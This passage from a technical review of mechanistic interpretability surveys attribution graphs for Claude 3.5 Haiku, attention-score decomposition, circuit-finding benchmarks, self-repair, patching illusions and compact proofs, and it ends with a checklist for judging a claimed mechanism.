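For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had ten million features and predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence. The replacement's reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

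To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each output back in as an "error node". The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output, but only by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. They also hold the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt, along with the divisors in layer normalisation. With these fixed, the input to each feature $t$ is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and token embeddings:

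$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Each term becomes an arrow in an attribution graph, which traces the output back to the words of the prompt. If attention could vary, $w_{s\to t}$ would depend on the features, and the contributions would no longer add up in this way.

#### Haiku's sum

For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size. On the first path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to features for sums ending in 5. The other path narrows the answer to near 92, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

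The intermediate feature for 6 and 9 has a mathematical explanation. Before the threshold, a feature that reads both numbers directly receives one contribution from each, so its inputs $f$ satisfy

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4).$$

A feature that responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So the model can't detect every pair that makes 5 in one step, and first needs features for narrower combinations.

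This finding mostly supports Nikankin and colleagues, since Haiku uses several rules in parallel. But the rules build on one another in a definite order, which the word "bag" does not suggest. Ameisen and colleagues also see the paths as roughly high- and low-precision versions of the clock method, although waves cannot describe some features, such as those for sums that begin with 95.

Haiku's graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to confirm it by intervening on the original model. In general, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Changes to the two models had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged quickly over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence for individual steps than for long chains of steps.

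### Finding out why a head attends where it does

Holding attention fixed hides the most important step on some prompts. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why a head attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

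Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They multiplied out attention scores as Huang and colleagues did to decompile small transformers, but used features instead of symbols and positions. Each term shows how much a pair of features, one at each of the two positions, adds to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, so they knew which heads' scores to examine.

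In the "Aunt Sally" example, earlier heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this result, apparently because other heads compensated, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

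For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. The origin of the features is still unclear, because error nodes hide most of what feeds into them.

When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, the method also showed one group of heads attending to "banana" when the stated colour fitted and another doing so when it did not. Substituting "red" for "yellow" in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. Surprisingly, Haiku did not seem to recall the colour first and then compare it with the question. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first. So checking a sum may involve a different mechanism from calculating one.

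Explaining one attention score doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because the softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to one word because another had a low score, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Kamath and colleagues present only a few worked examples, so readers can't tell from them how often the method succeeds.

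*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) breaks up attention scores another way, by splitting each head's combined query and key matrix into 64 independent parts. In the name-choosing task, 20 or fewer parts usually accounted for a score, and often only two or three did. That count depends on the cut-off rule, which discards the largest group of parts whose contributions sum to zero or less. The rule could leave few parts even if the contributions were random. More usefully, the method could trace connections between heads from normal runs alone, so it did not activate backup heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for small groups of directions whose meaning people can recognise, and attributes the scores to these.

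A different approach is to change the model. Dozens of attention components can contribute to one arrow in an attribution graph, but Draye and colleagues found that their sparse-attention training reduces that number enough to identify the heads responsible.

### Coverage of larger and newer models

Automated methods now search for circuits across several models and tasks. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of a model's components. Each training step picks a random number $k$, largely preserves the $k$ highest-ranked components, and pushes the others towards their activations from a prompt with a different answer. It then adjusts the ranking to help the model keep its original answer. In September 2026 the method led a public benchmark of 12 task and model combinations, with tasks including name choice and arithmetic. It scored 5.6 on average,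 and the next-best entry scored 1.95.

These scores measure how much of the full model's preference for the right answer remains when only the top-ranked components are intact, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A ranking that reproduced the full model's preference at every size would score almost exactly 1, but scores can be higher, so they are not percentages of behaviour explained. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does, perhaps because the ranking leaves out components that work against it, like the two heads that lower the right name's score in GPT-2 Small. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and gives too much weight to large circuits. They propose another measure, based on how often the right answer still scores higher than the alternative, but neither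 measure shows what the components compute.

The benchmark's largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the Qwen3.5 model that multiplies four-digit numbers without written steps. Results differed with model size even within the GPT-2 family. In a preliminary study of GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the choice of name, but not all of them attended to the names. For large models, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) offers an interactive tool for examining individual heads, which researchers can use to form hypotheses about what a head does before they intervene on it.

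## Checking that a recovered mechanism is the right one

The easiest way to check a claimed mechanism is to compare its outputs with the network's. Huang and colleagues required their extracted programs to match the network on at least 90% of inputs. This check catches an explanation that predicts the wrong outputs, but not one that reaches the right outputs by a different method. In order of increasing strength, researchers can also test their method on a network whose mechanism they already know, look for rival explanations, and design interventions that expose backup components and unused paths. For very small networks, they can prove that the mechanism guarantees a certain accuracy.

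### Networks with known answers

A method that finds the wrong circuit in a network researchers fully understand deserves little trust on other networks. *Tracr* provides such fully understood networks by compiling known programs into weights. But compiled weights are probably easier to read than trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of them are zero. A method could therefore find the circuit just by selecting the components with non-zero weights. Each quantity in a compiled network also has its own direction in the residual stream, whereas trained networks often store several quantities in overlapping directions.

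Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs and the other from a simplified account of how GPT-2 Small chooses between names. Their training procedure assigns each part of the circuit to a component of the network and adds two penalties to the usual loss:

- Swap an assigned component's activation for its value on another input, and make the same swap in the known circuit. Penalise any difference between the two outputs.
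- Swap the activation of a component that has no assigned part. Penalise any change in the output.

Without the penalty on unassigned components, those components still influenced the networks' answers. With both penalties, the networks' weights were distributed much like those of ordinary trained transformers.

They then tried several circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests each connection by intervening on it, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two. The benchmark may partly explain the new result, because subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which are unusually small in these networks. Each network performs only one task, so a method that works on them could still fail on a language model.

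*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Arora and colleagues' method led in September 2026, combines a network of this kind with four pretrained language models. It measures a circuit's faithfulness with the same kind of ratio as the normalised logit difference. A circuit scores 0 if it matches a network with every component replaced, and 1 if it matches the full network. A method's distance score is the average gap between this ratio and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

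For the network with a known circuit, the researchers could also measure how often a method ranks a true connection above a false one, which random guessing does about half the time.

| Method | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour on name choice | Ranking of true connections in the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Best gradient-based approximation | 0.03 | 0.81 |

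Exact patching matched GPT-2's behaviour best but did worse than random at recovering the known circuit in a different network. A method can therefore score well on faithfulness in one network and miss the true circuit in another. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, or that the effects of removing connections one at a time don't predict the effect of removing several together. The results don't show that exact patching is generally bad, because only one of the networks has a known circuit to check against.

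The benchmark also tests claims about single variables. If a model adds by carrying a one, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. To find the carry, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions so that swapping activations along them changes the answer as predicted. At the best layer, the answers matched the prediction 65% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 35% in Gemma-2-2B. For the position of the right option in a multiple-choice science question, they matched 84% and 88% of the time. The evidence for a single carry variable is therefore fairly weak, although the carry could be somewhere the researchers did not search. Features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many rarely active units, were no better for locating variables than the networks' ordinary dimensions.

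### When several explanations fit

A method can work perfectly and still leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with a network that computes exclusive or (XOR) using two hidden layers of three units each. The network is small enough that they could examine every possible circuit, and they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. When they tried to read each unit as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

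They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Exclusive or can be computed with different intermediate steps, either by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking that the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. With only these two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 ways to match the steps to groups of units such that every swap of activations had exactly the predicted effect, and both algorithms had such matches.

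Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithm and network rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. For circuits, they also test only whether part of the network works alone, not whether the full network depends on it. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model, and a similar comparison would probably rule out some of the 85 circuits. It would help less with the 159 matches, which had already passed an intervention test. Choosing the smallest circuit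 isn't a reliable way to find the right one either, since a network may well use a mechanism with one more unit than necessary.

The problem also arises in transformers. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer networks to predict sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. One mechanism looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Another summarises the whole sequence and uses the summary to adjust the prediction. The summary mechanism normally recognises sources from the training data, but they show with a simplified model that it can also predict new ones optimally. Optimal predictions therefore can't establish which mechanism a network uses. Attention can help distinguish them, because the second layer attends to a few relevant positions in the lookup mechanism but spreads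 its attention widely in the summary mechanism.

#### Deciding whether two networks share a mechanism

Sometimes the useful question is whether two networks work the same way, even if nobody can say how. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, proposed a test that doesn't require a description of either mechanism:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its performance on the task. The mechanism should stay the same.
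2. Compare the activations of one network with those of its own variant and with those of the other network, allowing for any linear transformation.
3. Record which is closer, then do the same starting from the other network. Repeat this for $n$ rounds.

If the two networks share a mechanism, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. With $s$ as the number of times it is closer, out of $2n$ comparisons, the score is

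$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score is 0 if a network's own variant is closer in all 20, and 1 if it is closer in 10.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on transformers with known algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote four algorithms that sort the numbers and two that count them, and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to produce 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the name-choice task, the average was 0.73 or higher within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

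The test improves on comparing activations directly, which Theiss and colleagues showed can make networks that compute the same function look unrelated. But it needs a reliable way to identify the components that don't matter, so a mistake in the circuit carries over into the variants. A high score can also be misleading. If the similarity measure were pure noise, a network's own variant would again be closer half the time and any two networks would score near 1, so it is essential to check the test on known algorithms.

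### How backup components hide an effect

Interventions can rule out explanations that merely fit the outputs, but removing a component can have little effect even when the network normally relies on it. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, backup heads took over when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. Such backups often restore only part of what is missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's score. Removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so later parts of the network have made up 0.3. In general,

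$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct contribution},$$

which here is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a language model with seven billion parameters while it recalled facts. When they removed a middle layer, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost score. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than before. Late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suggested that such backups come from dropout, which trains a network with random parts switched off. But this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

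Self-repair can occur even when no attention or feed-forward part follows the removed head. Suppose the right token's score is 15, of which a head in the last layer contributes 0.5, and removing this head makes the final vector about 2% shorter. Layer normalisation then scales up everything that remains by about 2%, so the score becomes $14.5\times1.02=14.79$, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair. The total amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the removal, so no fixed correction will recover a head's true importance. It is better to measure the head's direct contribution as well, and to repeat the removal with later components held at their normal values.

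Direct contributions can also be misleading, because a later layer may cancel what an earlier one wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers do this in ordinary runs, with nothing removed. In five of the seven model families they studied, the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors have the same length, the later one undoes about 20% of the earlier one. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The effect is absent from GPT-2, where many of the best-known circuits were found, so methods that work there may need more care in newer models.

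### How a patch can open an unused path

A patch can also have a large effect through a path that the network doesn't normally use. In Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+1\cdot h_3.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and $h_2$ is connected to the output but is always zero.

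We now run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The sum $h_1+h_2$ is 1 in the run on 1 and 5 in the run on 5, so the patch adds half the difference, 2, to each unit. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. Patching $h_3$ gives the same output, but here the signal passes through $h_2$, which never carries it in a normal run.

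Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In the name-choosing task, they used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that records which name came first. They searched a feed-forward part that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, as well as the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, and how often the model then chose the wrong one:

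| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward part | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the feed-forward part | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected portion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected portion | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole feed-forward part slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the portion of the direction that can't reach the output was removed. The direction in the residual stream easily passed the same test.

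Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects the true direction. In the three-unit network, patching along $h_3$ gives 5, but they get only 1.8 after removing the disconnected portion. However, this result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector to length 1, as is normally done when patching along a direction. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the directions.

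Wu and colleagues also argue that the search found nothing, because only 4.2% of answers flipped in a model that gets 91.6% right. Expecting more flips is reasonable for a complete variable, but it may be too strict for one of several components that do a job together. GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured as the difference between the two names' scores, lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a large change even though GPT-2 still favours the right name. The two groups disagree mostly about whether to call the result an illusion. The results in the table are good reason to doubt that GPT-2 uses this direction to record the order of the names.

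### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues' successful edits to a middle layer don't confirm that the model stores facts there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that editing can also succeed in layers where tracing suggests the fact is not stored, and that tracing results are little help in choosing which layer to edit. So an edit that works in the traced layer doesn't show that this layer is necessary or the best one available, or that edits work better where tracing gives a stronger signal.

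Suppose, for example, that an early layer gives "Seattle" a score of 4 and "Paris" a score of 0. Someone then edits a later layer so that it adds 6 to "Paris" whenever the prompt mentions the Space Needle. The model now answers "Paris", because 6 is greater than 4, but the original fact is still in the early layer.

Makelov and colleagues connect this to misleading patches. They show that patching a single direction in a feed-forward layer has nearly the same effect as the kind of simple weight edit Meng and colleagues used. Such an edit can therefore change the answer by activating a path the model doesn't normally use, whether or not the fact is stored there. A successful edit is good evidence that the edited location can control the answer. To support a claim about storage, researchers would also have to show that disrupting the traced location removes the fact and that disrupting other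 locations does not, and check for backup components that could supply the fact when the traced location is disrupted.

### Proving that a mechanism works

Interventions test a sample of inputs, so they can miss rare cases in which the mechanism fails. A proof covers every input in a stated set. Running the network on all of them is always enough to prove its accuracy, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding of the mechanism. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used knowledge of the mechanism to shorten the proof.

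Their networks are one-layer transformers that output the largest number in a short list. The mechanism has two parts: the head attends more strongly to larger numbers, and it copies whatever it attends to. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest attention weight that the largest number can receive. Suppose that its value vector puts the right answer ahead of any other by at least $M$, and that the vectors at other positions put it behind by at most $\ell$. The network must then be right whenever

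$$\alpha M>(1-\alpha)\,\ell.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, $M=10$ and $\ell=20$, the two sides are 9 and 2, so the proof covers every list that meets these limits. With $\alpha=0.6$, the sides are 6 and 8 and the proof fails, although the network might still be right.

Checking every list of four numbers from 0 to 63 means running the network on $64^4$ lists, or about 16.8 million. The numbers in the inequality come from tables with one entry for each pair of symbols, or only $64^2=4{,}096$ entries per table. This smaller check depends on the explanation, because if the head attended to large numbers only some of the time, $\alpha$ would be small and the guaranteed accuracy would be low.

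Gross and colleagues used 102 proof strategies to bound the accuracy of 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave bounds closer to the true accuracy. The test is strict because the proof must assume the worst possible value for anything the explanation omits. But a tight bound doesn't show that the explanation is unique, since two different arguments might prove the same accuracy.

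The worst-case assumption also limits the method to small models. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that follow no pattern. In a normal run they mostly cancel, but a short proof can't check every combination, so it has to allow for all of them pushing the output towards the wrong answer. These allowances for error compound from layer to layer. If each layer doubled the possible error, 12 layers would multiply it by 4,096, and the bound would be useless. Checking every input instead is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Ordinary text also has no exact rule that defines the right answer.

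### A checklist for a claimed mechanism

Few explanations of a large model will pass every check below. Some failures are reasons to narrow the claim, and others are reasons to reject it.

| Check | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|
| The claim names the task, the inputs and the components, and some possible result would contradict it | Don't accept it yet, because no experiment can test it |
| It predicts the network's outputs on new inputs, including its mistakes | Reject it, or limit it to the inputs where it holds |
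| The method finds known circuits in trained networks, not just compiled ones | Treat the mechanism as a hypothesis that needs other evidence |
| An experiment separates it from the most plausible rivals | Claim only what the rivals have in common |
| Removing the components has the predicted effect | Look for backups and measure direct contributions before rejecting it |
| A patched direction varies in normal runs and can affect the output without its disconnected portion | Reject the claim that the network normally uses that direction |
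| The same mechanism appears with other seeds | Limit the claim to the network studied |
| For a small network, the mechanism yields a short proof with a bound near the measured accuracy | Look for a missing part, or for irregularities that the proof can't handle |
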